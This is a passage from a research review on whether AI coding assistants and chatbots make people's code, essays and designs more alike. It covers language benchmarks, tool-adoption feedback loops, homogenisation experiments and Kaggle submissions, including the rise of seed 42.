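Most of the programs DeepSeek-V3 got wrong in Erlang and Racket did not compile, so its main difficulty was writing valid code. Lack of training data probably explains much of this, but the test may exaggerate the gap between these languages and popular ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 problems in Erlang, including hundreds of easy ones, which may partly reflect a LeetCode rule about how to lay out an answer. Many LeetCode problems also have published solutions in popular languages, which models may have memorised.

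*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested models in twelve languages, using recent contest problems to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the solutions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% of the problems in Python, 70.5% in Rust and 54.1% in Scala. It solved 71.0% in Kotlin but only 57.3% in C#, although C# is more widely used. Qwen3-235B solved 74.0% in Python but only 47.7% in Rust. Since Rust was nearly as easy as Python for one model and much harder for the other, results must also depend on how developers train each model.

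Gu and colleagues also had coding tools build 17 small applications, such as a library management system, with six stacks. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude 4 Sonnet, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. The experimenter's only help was to pass error messages back to the tool. With Django, with React and Express, or with Vue and Spring Boot, most applications worked within one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and the Rust framework Actix, many needed more than five attempts or never worked.

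In another test, with more specialised applications, mainstream stacks usually needed one or two rounds of correction and niche ones five to ten. But the stacks differed in more than popularity. FastAPI has slightly more stars on GitHub than Django, yet the stack that included FastAPI did much worse than the one with Django. Many of the weaker stacks are newer, and Rust's compiler rejects mistakes that other languages would let through, so Rust applications may need more rounds of correction.

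### Rare languages in 2026

Newer models still make more coding mistakes in less common languages. According to *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), 24% of GPT-5's programs in Haskell failed to compile, compared with 14% in OCaml and 5% in Java. However, an agent can read the compiler's error message and try again.

To measure how much the choice of programming language matters, Wu, Anderson and Guha gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 contest problems in each of four languages, and let the agents see and run all the tests. Accuracy hardly differed between languages, except that the small open model Gemma did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problems, agents generated 1.28 to 1.69 times as much text in OCaml as in Python, much of it to correct errors. Agents sometimes solved a problem in Python first and then translated the solution.

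The extra cost is small for tasks of this size. All 400 runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $100, or 25 cents each, so a 69% surcharge would add less than 20 cents per problem. A similar percentage would matter more to a company with many large projects, though it is unclear whether the percentage would stay the same.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested coding agents in four languages that almost nobody uses for real work, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the short problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. In the hardest languages, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 problems instead of 79, and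 Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Strong agents can work in a language with little training data, but they may rely on a common language to do it.

Attempts to improve how models write new languages used for real work have had limited success. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions came out in 2024. Four older models, including GPT-4o, solved 0% to 1% of the hard problems in these languages, compared with 59% to 89% in Python and Java. Adding worked examples or relevant documentation to the request helped less than further training on the little public code available, but even that training raised the success rate to only about 15%. Combining it with an existing model's ability to follow instructions raised the rate above 25%.

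Documentation alone was therefore a poor substitute for training data in these models. The models also had only one attempt and could not run their code, whereas the agents in the other two studies could. A manual may be much more useful to stronger models that can test each attempt, but Giagnorio and colleagues did not study that combination.

### How the preference could reinforce itself

Gu and colleagues propose that popular tools get better AI help, which leads more people to adopt them. These users' projects then add to the public code that later models learn from, which further improves the help. Ong describes much the same loop, in which agents' recommendations link training data to adoption.

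Copying past usage does not by itself make a popular tool more popular, so such a loop requires something more. Suppose 60% of people who decide for themselves choose tool A and the rest choose B. Suppose also that half of all projects leave the choice to an assistant, and that each new model learns from the previous period's projects. If the model picks A exactly as often as those projects used it, A's share stays at 60%.

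Now suppose the model exaggerates the shares as a temperature of 0.5 would. It picks A 69% of the time, which raises A's share of all projects to 65%. The next model is trained on those projects, picks A 77% of the time and brings the share to 68%. The increases get smaller until the share settles at 75%. In this example it stays well below 100% because half of the projects still choose independently. The first five points of the increase come from narrow suggestions alone, and the other ten come from the loop. Evidence that assistants raise a tool's share would therefore not by itself show that the effect reinforces itself.

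#### From better help to adoption

Gu and colleagues have measured the performance gap, at least for very rare languages and older models. It is much less certain whether this gap changes what people adopt. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, as saying that the team picked a stack the model was already good at using. The choice clearly depended on how well the AI could help, but the case is unusual because the team was building an AI product.

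GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* cites language rankings as broader evidence. TypeScript passed both Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to rank first among the languages people use on GitHub. According to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*, TypeScript had 2.63 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier. Python had grown by 48% and JavaScript by 25%.

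These numbers fit the proposed loop poorly. They imply that a year earlier TypeScript had about 1.6 million contributors, while Python and JavaScript each had about 1.7 million. If AI simply favoured the largest language, TypeScript should not have overtaken both. AI may still have contributed in another way, since TypeScript's checks catch some of an assistant's mistakes before the program runs. But several popular web frameworks also create new projects in TypeScript by default, and the language was already growing quickly the year before, so a ranking cannot separate AI's effect from these other factors.

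Other languages have also grown or shrunk when the loop would predict the opposite. Gu and colleagues list Java as declining gradually over five years and Rust as growing rapidly, although all five models solved more problems in Java than in Rust. Assistants were not yet common for much of that period, so this is weak evidence about their effect. The growth of new languages is more recent. Giagnorio and colleagues counted 560 Gleam projects on GitHub before March 2024 and about 2,900 in July 2025. MoonBit grew from 7 to about 400. Both languages started small and might have grown faster with better AI support, but the lack of it did not stop people from trying them.

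Assistants may even make unfamiliar languages more attractive. A programmer new to OCaml once needed weeks to become productive in it, but an agent can now solve small problems in OCaml about as reliably as in Python. This reduces the advantage of a popular language for the programmer, even if the agent still costs less to run in Python. Daniotti and colleagues found that programmers tried slightly more new libraries as they used more AI, which suggests a similar effect.

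#### From adoption to the next model's preferences

A tool with more users probably appears in more public code, but the connection is loose. Companies keep much of their code private, and when an assistant writes a feature from scratch instead of using an existing product, no product gains public code. Model developers also decide which data to keep and how heavily to weight it, so a tool's share of public code may not match its share of the training data.

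A tool can stop being a model's default choice even when a large amount of older code uses it. Claude Code switched from Prisma to the younger Drizzle, and Ong reports a similar change from Jest to the newer test tool Vitest. Ong attributes these changes to more recent training data, which is plausible, although Amplifying has not measured what the models learned from.

If recent code influences models more than old code does, the feedback loop could help a growing tool overtake the leading one sooner, instead of protecting the leader. The growing tool would appear in more new projects, become the next model's default and then gain users even faster.

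Neither group claims to have shown the whole loop. Gu and colleagues leave open how much AI adds to the advantages popular tools already had, and Ong says Amplifying has not measured the loop from end to end. The sudden changes in defaults make part of it testable. If assistants drive adoption, Drizzle's use in new projects should have risen faster relative to Prisma's soon after the release of the models that favoured it, especially among teams using those models. Showing the whole loop would also require evidence that this extra use made later models favour Drizzle more strongly.

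## Experiments with programmers and designers

Randomised experiments can show whether the narrow range of assistants' suggestions makes people's finished work more alike. Few such experiments involve programming. Many more involve writing and product ideas, and those experiments have conflicting results.

### Twenty programmers with and without Copilot

In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, 20 students, all but one of them graduate students, each solved four short Python problems. They used GitHub Copilot's chat, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for two problems and worked without it on the other two. Half started with the assistant and half without, so that practice and tiredness would affect both conditions equally. They had about 15 minutes per problem but could take longer. Saghi and colleagues turned off automatic code completion because in trial runs it often supplied most of a solution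 before participants had thought about the problem. Participants therefore saw only suggestions they had asked for.

In each condition, one problem was algorithmic, with an explicit limit on the time or memory the program could use. The other was a system design problem that asked for an application or feature, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts, and set no such limit.

The assistant improved the solutions. Two experts rated 32 of the 40 assisted solutions as correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. The number that ran without errors rose from 19 to 35, and total working time fell from 703 to 566 minutes. Assisted programs were also longer, averaging 75 lines instead of 46, and scored lower on an automatic measure of maintainability (76 against 86), although the experiment did not include any maintenance work.

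The assistant also made the algorithmic solutions more alike. Among those that were at least partly correct, the average pairwise distance between embeddings was 44.9% lower with assistance, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.005). For system design, the distance was 15.0% higher with assistance, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.324). Answers to two of the four design questions varied more with the assistant, and answers to the other two varied less.

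Saghi and colleagues suggest that an algorithmic problem has few reasonable solutions and that the assistant steers people towards the standard ones, while a design problem leaves more to the person. Consistent with this, participants had fewer moments of insight when they used the assistant, and coming up with ideas was the only stage that took them significantly less time. One participant said that with the assistant, "I could just stop thinking at any moment".

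Some of the convergence may be desirable. A limit on running time or memory rules out many approaches, so the assistant may have led people to the few algorithms that meet it. The experts rated whether a solution's logic would give the right output, so their ratings don't show whether some of the variety among unassisted solutions came from programs that were too slow.

### A result based on few solutions

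Saghi and colleagues drew each participant's problems at random without evening out the numbers, and two of the algorithmic questions ended up with almost no solutions in one condition. The counts below follow from the number of distinct ideas they list for each question and the percentage of participants it represents:

| Algorithmic question | Unassisted solutions | Assisted solutions | Average distance, unassisted | Average distance, assisted |
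|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 2 | 0.361 | 0.231 |
| A2 | 8 | 6 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| A3 | 7 | 1 | no comparison | no comparison |
| A4 | 1 | 11 | no comparison | no comparison |

Only A1 and A2 allow a comparison between assisted and unassisted answers to the same question, because measuring distance requires at least two solutions in each group. More than half of the assisted solutions were for A4, which only one person attempted unassisted. The assisted figure for A1 is the distance between just two programs. Solutions to both A1 and A2 were closer together with the assistant, and this remained true in every alternative analysis that Saghi and colleagues ran. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but two questions are too few to establish how large the effect is on algorithmic problems in general.

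The counts of ideas are less clear. Saghi and colleagues report 18 unique ideas in each condition, but their subtotals for the two types of problem add up to 20 without the assistant and 19 with it, and their figures for individual questions add up to 25 and 22. They may have counted an idea once when it solved several questions, but they do not explain the mismatch. The subtotals show fewer unique ideas with the assistant for algorithmic problems (6 instead of 9) and more for system design (13 instead of 11). Neither difference was statistically significant.

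Another limit is that unassisted participants could use only the code editor, with no web search or documentation. This isolates the assistant's effect, but few programmers work that way. Web search is also a shared source, so replacing it with an assistant may reduce variety by less than the experiment suggests.

The experiment also did not test the choice of stack, where models' defaults are best documented. Participants designed features within a setting the question specified, and they used almost no external libraries, averaging 0.06 per unassisted solution and 0.22 per assisted one. The lack of a clear effect for system design is therefore not evidence that teams' databases and frameworks stay varied when they use an assistant.

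### Four ways of working with the model

Saghi and colleagues sorted the participants by which parts of the work they left to the model:

| Way of working | Participants | Moments of insight | Unique ideas per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer: the person has the idea, the model writes the code | 8 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Verifier: the person writes the code, the model tests or debugs it | 4 | at least 16 | not reported |
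| Brainstormer: the model supplies the idea and the code, the person checks them | 3 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Copilot: the model helps at every stage | 5 | 7 | 0.66 |

People who came up with the ideas themselves had several times as many moments of insight per person as the others. Saghi and colleagues also conclude that these people's solutions were more diverse, but the evidence for this is weak. They don't report pairwise distances for the four groups. Their published averages are consistent with 11 solutions in the Implementer group, 7 in the Brainstormer group and 6 in the Copilot group, which would make the ratios 8 of 11, 3 of 7 and 4 of 6. With one more original solution, the Copilot group would have had a higher ratio than the Implementer group.

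Participants also chose how to work, and some relied on the assistant for everything because they were struggling. They might have had few original ideas without it. Saghi and colleagues therefore treat the advantage of coming up with ideas oneself as a hypothesis for future experiments.

Research on writing gives the hypothesis some support. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared texts on the same topics that people wrote alone, wrote mainly themselves with AI help, or left mainly to the AI. Argumentative essays were less diverse when the AI did most of the writing than in either of the other cases (p < 0.001). Stories showed the same pattern, but with weaker statistical support. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found that stories were also of higher quality when people helped find and outline the idea than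 when they only confirmed what the AI proposed.

### Individual gains and collective losses

The worry that an assistant might help each person while making the group's work more alike comes largely from research on writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. A third of them worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence story idea or up to five, and 88% of them asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

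Access to one idea raised the stories' ratings by 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. Access to five ideas raised them by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness. The usefulness rating included whether the story could become a published book. Writers who did poorly on an earlier creativity test gained most, while the most creative gained little.

But the assisted stories were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea than without AI, and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range across all the unassisted stories. Offering up to five ideas instead of one improved the stories but restored little of the variety, so a longer list of suggestions may not be enough to keep people's work different.

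Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI and no one is personally worse off for the lost variety. They also found that assisted stories resembled the AI's ideas more closely than unassisted ones did, which suggests that writers stayed near the starting point the AI gave them.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, tested whether such narrowing happens within each person's ideas or only between different people's ideas. They analysed lists of ideas from 33 people, who each used ChatGPT for some questions and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for others. Two of the four questions were product design tasks, improving a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle. The other two asked what would follow from an impossible event,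 such as gravity becoming very weak. Participants had eight minutes per question.

People produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and these covered 27% more categories. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, at an average distance from the middle of that person's own list of 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards. But their distance from the middle of everyone's ideas was smaller with ChatGPT, at 0.24 compared with 0.28 (p = 0.038). Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas rather than locking each person into one line of thought.

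The difference is only just statistically significant, and the number of ideas that nobody else had did not reliably differ between conditions. Still, both conditions gave people a tool, and even a small, fixed deck of cards left their ideas more varied than ChatGPT did. This suggests that the narrowing depends on what the tool provides. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people draw on their own experience to interpret a card, whereas a ChatGPT answer already looks finished.

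They found no sign that thinking first leads to more varied ideas. About two-thirds of participants wrote down several ideas of their own before using ChatGPT, yet their ideas were as alike as those of people who asked it immediately. This is some evidence against the hypothesis from the programming experiment, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The people who started with their own ideas also went on to ask ChatGPT for more, whereas an Implementer left only the coding to the model.

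An earlier experiment links the narrowing in people's work to how developers train the model. According to Anderson and colleagues, Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with one of two versions of GPT-3. The essays became more alike only with the version that was further trained to follow instructions. This fits the evidence that post-training makes models' own output less varied.

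### A larger trial without narrower ideas

The largest of these experiments suggests the opposite. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), 1,053 first-year business and economics students had 45 minutes to recommend how their university's shop could reach more alumni and sell more to them. Each class received access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a short course in causal reasoning, both, or neither. Master's students graded the answers, which were limited to 180 words. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI.

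ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.09. Answers contained about two more ideas each and came closer to what three experts recommended. About half of the gain in grades remained after Asirvatham and colleagues controlled for the number of ideas, the logic and the writing style, so ChatGPT probably improved the substance of the answers as well as their presentation. But students' ideas did not become measurably more alike: the average distance between one student's ideas and everyone else's changed by −0.002 (standard error 0.002), compared with an average of 0.624.

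This measure is not very sensitive. It compares each student with all the others, only about half of whom had ChatGPT, so a fall in distance among ChatGPT users would appear at roughly half its true size. It also seems to average the distances between all pairs of ideas in two answers. Because the ideas within an answer differ from one another, two students with the same seven ideas would still be about 0.51 apart. Allowing for both problems, the result is compatible with ChatGPT users having moved up to about a tenth of the way from ordinary answers to identical lists. This is good evidence against strong narrowing on this task, but it doesn't rule out a weak effect.

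The reasoning course, which taught students to explain why a recommendation would work and when it might fail, did make ideas more varied. It raised the average distance by 0.018, about half a standard deviation. The gain was just as large among students who also had ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available.

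*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also found no narrowing in students' essays. It suggests that open-ended questions may protect variety because they allow many valid answers. However, Doshi and Hauser's writers could write about almost anything, and their stories still became more alike. Alternatively, some tasks may have little variety to lose. Beginners asked how to promote a shop may all think of discounts and social media, with or without ChatGPT. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the same problem of displacement arises with popular databases.

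Studies may also disagree because they measure different things, such as wording or underlying ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared 372,793 applicants' university admission essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The wording became more varied, but the ideas became more alike. Burtch's study of machine-learning contests found roughly the reverse, with more similar text but no evidence of more similar approaches. Wording serves different purposes in essays and programs, so neither result can be assumed to apply to the other kind of text.

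Overall, the research favours a small average effect. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports an analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer that found narrowing in laboratory studies and a small but significant reduction in diversity under real-world conditions. The 44.9% fall in the programming experiment looks much larger, but distances from different embeddings are not directly comparable, and narrow algorithmic problems may well make convergence on a single answer more likely.

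### Design fixation and product ideas

Even without AI, designers face a related problem called design fixation, which means staying too close to an example they have seen. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) traces research on fixation back to work by Jansson and Smith in 1991, and explains that an example's surface features come to mind easily afterwards. Designers may then copy how the example looks instead of working out why it succeeds.

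*Innovating with Generative AI* reports that online design contests produce better designs on average, but much less original ones, when designers can see the leading entries than when entries stay hidden. The same exposure improves quality and reduces originality, much as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) tested whether AI images help designers break away from an example. Designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar with an AI image generator, with commonly used sources of inspiration, or with neither. Those who saw AI images showed more fixation than the others. In some cases, they copied the AI's images instead of the original example ("fixation displacement").

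Fixation makes design more uniform across an industry only if the AI shows designers similar images. If ten designers each fixate on a different image, each one's sketches will be alike, but the ten sets will still differ. Anderson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which each person's ideas were varied but resembled other people's. A study that measures only how closely designers follow an example therefore can't show whether they have become more alike.

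The form of a suggestion may also matter. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, notes that experiments on generative AI and fixation have given contradictory results. Its developers thought polished images might encourage fixation, so the tool shows AI designs as rougher, lower-resolution images. This reasoning resembles Anderson and colleagues' point about cards that need interpretation. Ready-to-run code is like a polished image, and some programmers in the Copilot experiment complained that they had asked for help with ideas and received a complete solution.

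In the most striking case of convergence in product design, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, a very specific brief. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes this task as one of five brainstorming experiments. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas overlapped with others, while the ideas of people without it were all different. Nine ChatGPT users named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". They probably copied the name, since nine people are unlikely to invent it independently, and sharing it may exaggerate how similar their toys were. Across the five experiments, variety fell significantly in 37 of 45 comparisons.

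A more practical task gave a similar result. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Doshi, Hauser and co-authors review four of their studies, including one on finding solutions for a circular economy, where products and materials stay in use for longer. In all four studies, AI assistance improved individual work but reduced the variety of the group's work.

Product ideas from models working alone also tend to be alike, but researchers disagree about how easily users can change this. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts designed to prevent fixation made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions as a whole stayed similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) made generated product ideas almost as varied as human ones by combining models from several companies and varying the instructions.

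These results are weaker evidence about physical engineering than they might seem, because the experiments end with a sketch or a written idea, before anyone calculates loads, chooses materials or pays for a prototype. Those later steps could restore variety if factories have different machines, or reduce it further if only one of the original ideas is affordable.

### From individuals to teams

In these experiments, people worked alone on the same task. This is more like separate companies facing the same problem than like one team, whose members usually divide the work and agree on a single design. The results are therefore better evidence about variety between teams than within them.

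Within a team, the variety of proposals depends heavily on when people consult the assistant. Suppose three engineers each bring one proposal to a meeting and there are four workable approaches. If they choose independently and all four are equally popular, the chance that all three bring the same one is 6%. If each asks an assistant first, and so has a 70% chance of choosing its usual recommendation and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others, the chance rises to 35%. Engineers who all brought the same proposal would have no alternatives to compare, and they might take their agreement as a sign that the proposal is good.

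Anderson and colleagues suggest that participants kept their own lists varied because they could see when they were repeating themselves, but they could not see what other people had written. Teammates who compare proposals can notice overlap and look for an alternative. Unconnected companies can rarely make that comparison, so shared suggestions may reduce variety more between companies than within a team that discusses its options.

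The way a team judges proposals can reduce variety. In the trial by Asirvatham and colleagues, ideas one standard deviation further from everyone else's received grades about 0.3 points lower when other features of the answer were equal. Reviewers who check code against a fixed list may similarly favour the usual solution, even if engineers propose a variety. Incentives can counteract this. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) found that writers using AI produced more varied work when their reward depended on being original relative to their peers. Engineering teams seldom have a reason to reward difference for its own sake, and they probably shouldn't do so for routine work.

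Short experiments also capture only the first version of the code. A team may rewrite its code many times after testing it and hearing from users. These rewrites can remove the assistant's influence, or strengthen it if the same assistant does the rewriting. Fifteen minutes may be a realistic test for a small function that nobody revisits, but it is too short to show much about an architecture, which many people develop over months.

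The chat experiments may understate how much agents reduce variety, because people delegate more to agents. The programmers who let the model supply both the idea and the code came closest to working with an agent, and they had the lowest share of unique ideas, though there were only three of them.

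## Kaggle contests: many solutions to the same problem

Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest gets the same data and the same goal, such as predicting a shop's sales. The same formula scores every entry, so differences between entries don't come from different goals. People also choose to submit this work, often after weeks of revision, whereas the Copilot experiment used short exercises.

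Many contestants publish their code, so researchers can compare entries from before and after AI assistants. Burtch studied 61,565 public Python submissions from 28,926 people in 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The study excluded practice contests and entries made with Kaggle's function for copying another person's code. To measure similarity, Burtch used only each person's last entry before the deadline.

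An entry is usually a single program that loads data, trains a model and writes out predictions, so contests can't show whether teams choose the same databases or software architectures. They also show little about the choice of language, because most programs people share on Kaggle are in Python. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that Python's share was about 95% and had been growing since 2016.

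### The spread of seed 42

The clearest sign of convergence is the growing use of 42 as a random seed. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a seed used 42. Contestants may converge on a library because it is better than its rivals, but they have no such reason to choose 42 over other seeds.

Burtch measured the change with an interrupted time-series regression, which fits one straight line to the data before an event and another to the data after it:

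y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Post + β₃(t × Post) + error

Here y is the outcome and t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, with negative values for earlier months. Post is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the level at the release date predicted from the earlier trend, β₁ is the slope (the monthly change) before the release, and β₂ is any sudden jump at the release. β₃ is the change in slope after the release, so the new slope is β₁ + β₃.

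For seed 42, the share rose by 0.315 percentage points a month before the release (β₁). The monthly rise then increased by 0.918 points (β₃) to about 1.23, nearly four times the earlier rate. (The paper's text gives the new rate as 0.92, but that is only the change in slope. At 0.92 points a month, the share would have reached about 81% by May 2026.) There was no significant jump at the release, which makes sense if people took up assistants gradually.

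The same thing happened outside contests. In a sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share of seeded files using 42 was rising by 0.21 percentage points a month before the release, and the monthly rise increased by 0.89 points afterward. By early 2026 the share exceeded 70%.

### Text converged, but approaches did not measurably

Burtch then applied the same regression to whole programs, using TF-IDF for surface form and the voyage-code-3 embedding for approach:

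| Measure within a contest | Level at release | Change in monthly trend (β₃) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form: pairwise distance | 0.78 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Surface form: effective rank | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Approach: pairwise distance | 0.56 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Approach: effective rank | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

A fall of 0.0017 a month adds up to about 0.07 over the 43 months to mid-2026, or 9% of the starting distance. That is about one standard deviation of the differences between contests. If those differences follow a bell curve, text in an average contest would now be as uniform as text in the most uniform sixth of contests would otherwise have been.

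Effective rank had been rising by 0.05 a month before the release and fell by 0.11 a month afterwards, which took the fitted value from about 33 to 28. Nearly a third of the estimated effect therefore comes from the end of the earlier rise, and that part counts as an effect only if the rise would otherwise have continued.

Neither measure of approach changed significantly, but effective rank gives stronger evidence against a large change than pairwise distance does. The interval for pairwise distance includes a monthly fall of 0.0021, so approaches could have converged as fast as the text did, and Burtch doesn't report a test of whether the two trends differ. For effective rank, even the lowest value in the interval adds up to a loss of less than one direction out of 25 by mid-2026. Together with the matching result from the Cohere embedding, this is good evidence against a large narrowing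 of approaches, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

The first version of Burtch's paper, from July 2026, reported that the range of approaches might even have expanded modestly. The later version drops this suggestion, and the estimate of +0.044 is too uncertain to support it.

Contestants' write-ups also show no sign of narrowing. Bönisch and Losaria had a language model list the technologies mentioned in 4,419 write-ups, mostly by leading teams. The effective number of technologies per year was still growing in mid-2025. This is weak evidence against narrowing, since the number can grow because there are more write-ups or more varied contests, and teams also mention methods that failed.

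### Which parts of the code became more alike

Burtch sorted the tokens in each program by their role and measured text distance separately for each role:

| Part of the code | Monthly change in distance after release |
|---|---|
| Library names | −0.0031 |
| Variable names | −0.0030 |
| Function calls | −0.0026 |
| Names of function settings | −0.0024 |
| Numbers given to functions | −0.0002 (not significant) |
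| Text given to functions | +0.0002 (not significant) |

Calls to functions that load data, rearrange it and draw charts converged, while calls to learning algorithms did not (p = 0.43). This result comes from the literal tokens, so the conclusion that approaches stayed varied doesn't rest entirely on a neural network's measure of how similar programs are. The numbers given to functions also remained varied. This may be because they include settings, such as how many decision trees to build, that contestants often tune for a better score.

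Library names converged as quickly as variable names. The paper groups both under syntax, but programs that use the same library also share its faults. This matters little if contestants now load the same charting package, but would matter more if they had moved to one framework for training models. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases.

Submissions whose text was already conventional converged the most, while the most distinctive submissions stayed about as distinctive as before.

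### Whether AI caused the change

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so there is no comparable group of contestants without it. Anything else that changed the trend around the same time would look like an effect of AI in the regression. For example, Bönisch and Losaria show that PyTorch overtook TensorFlow, a rival framework for training models, in late 2023. PyTorch had been catching up for years, and a shift like this can make programs look more or less similar whether or not assistants encouraged it.

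Burtch ruled out several simpler explanations. The fall in effective rank was nearly as large (0.13 a month) after adjusting for each contest's description, size and prize, so it probably wasn't caused by contests moving towards subjects that leave less room for variety. Copying is also an unlikely cause, because the share of entries copied through Kaggle's own function levelled off after the release, and removing near-identical programs by different people made little difference.

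Another possible explanation is that assistants brought in beginners who submit whatever the model writes. Burtch therefore followed veterans who had submitted code before ChatGPT and compared each person's later entries with their own earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, the text of veterans' entries was 0.032 closer to that of other entries in the same contest (p = 0.04), but their approaches had barely changed (−0.002, p = 0.92). Newcomers may still explain part of the overall change, since the change among veterans was only about half as large. They may even have contributed to the change among veterans, because the pool of other entries appears to include newcomers' work.

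#### Detecting AI from comments

The most direct evidence of AI use comes from code comments. Burtch trained a classifier on comments from before ChatGPT and on comments that four language models wrote for the same contests. In ten contests not used for training, it flagged 1.7% of the human programs and 87% to 96% of the generated ones. Among real submissions, the share it flagged rose from about 1% to 17% by mid-2026. Actual AI use is probably much higher, because people can delete or rewrite an assistant's comments.

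Submissions with more AI-like comments were more likely to use seed 42. Those at the top of the classifier's scale were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use it than those at the bottom, after controlling for the contestant and the contest. The difference was 10.2 points after also controlling for the month, so the link isn't just a result of AI and seed 42 both becoming more common over time.

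Contests with a larger share of flagged submissions had more uniform text. Each additional ten percentage points in that share was associated with a 0.017 lower pairwise distance between texts (p < 0.001). The distance between approaches was also lower, by 0.009 (p = 0.028), even after Burtch removed the part that similar text could explain. The effective rank for approach was not significantly associated with the share of flagged submissions.

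This weakens the claim that AI doesn't change people's approaches, though it doesn't contradict the flat trend. If the association were causal, the rise in flagged submissions from 1% to 17% would have brought approaches closer by only about 0.014, a change the regression over time could easily miss. But the association may not be causal, since a well-known standard solution to a contest might lead people both to rely on an assistant and to use similar methods.

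### What people specify and what they leave open

The breakdown by parts of the code fits Burtch's explanation that people's work converges in the choices they leave to the assistant. Contestants have little reason to tell the assistant how to load a file, but they may well tell it which algorithm to use.

Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar pattern in product design. Ideas scored 0.74 for diversity when a person picked the problem and an AI agent proposed the solution, but 0.58 when an agent repeatedly revised its own ideas to make them bolder. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas.

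Burtch's data do not include the contestants' requests, however, so we don't know what they specified. Some of the variety in approach could also come from the AI models. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, had agents attempt past Kaggle contests without a person choosing the method. With the stronger AI models, the agents' first five ideas for a contest used an average of 3.5 types of machine-learning model, although some of the agents' instructions asked for variety.

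#### When agents choose the method

If the delegation explanation is right, approaches should begin to converge once people let agents choose them. How far they converge may depend on the agent as well as the language model it runs. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 model in two agents. In AIDE, 70% of first drafts planned to use either boosted decision trees or convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images. In the other agent, the four most common categories of model together accounted for 68% of first drafts. *FML-bench* (2025) found that Claude Code explored less widely than AIDE and another research agent. These results come from 2025 models, and newer models may behave differently.

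Developers of agents have a reason to preserve some variety. When Audran-Reiss and colleagues told agents to produce similar ideas, the share of attempts that would have won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one design and 8.4 in another. But this is variety among one agent's drafts. If a hundred contestants run the same agent, each may get five different drafts, and all may still submit the same one because it scores best.

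Agents may also learn their methods from the same sources. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collected advice from winning solutions to 148 contests. The advice more than doubled an agent's average score on 12 other contests. NVIDIA offers a plugin that lets agents search leading teams' write-ups and reproduce their programs. People also learned from past winners before AI, but a plugin can give every user the same summary of those winners' methods. Nobody has measured whether this makes contestants' approaches more alike.

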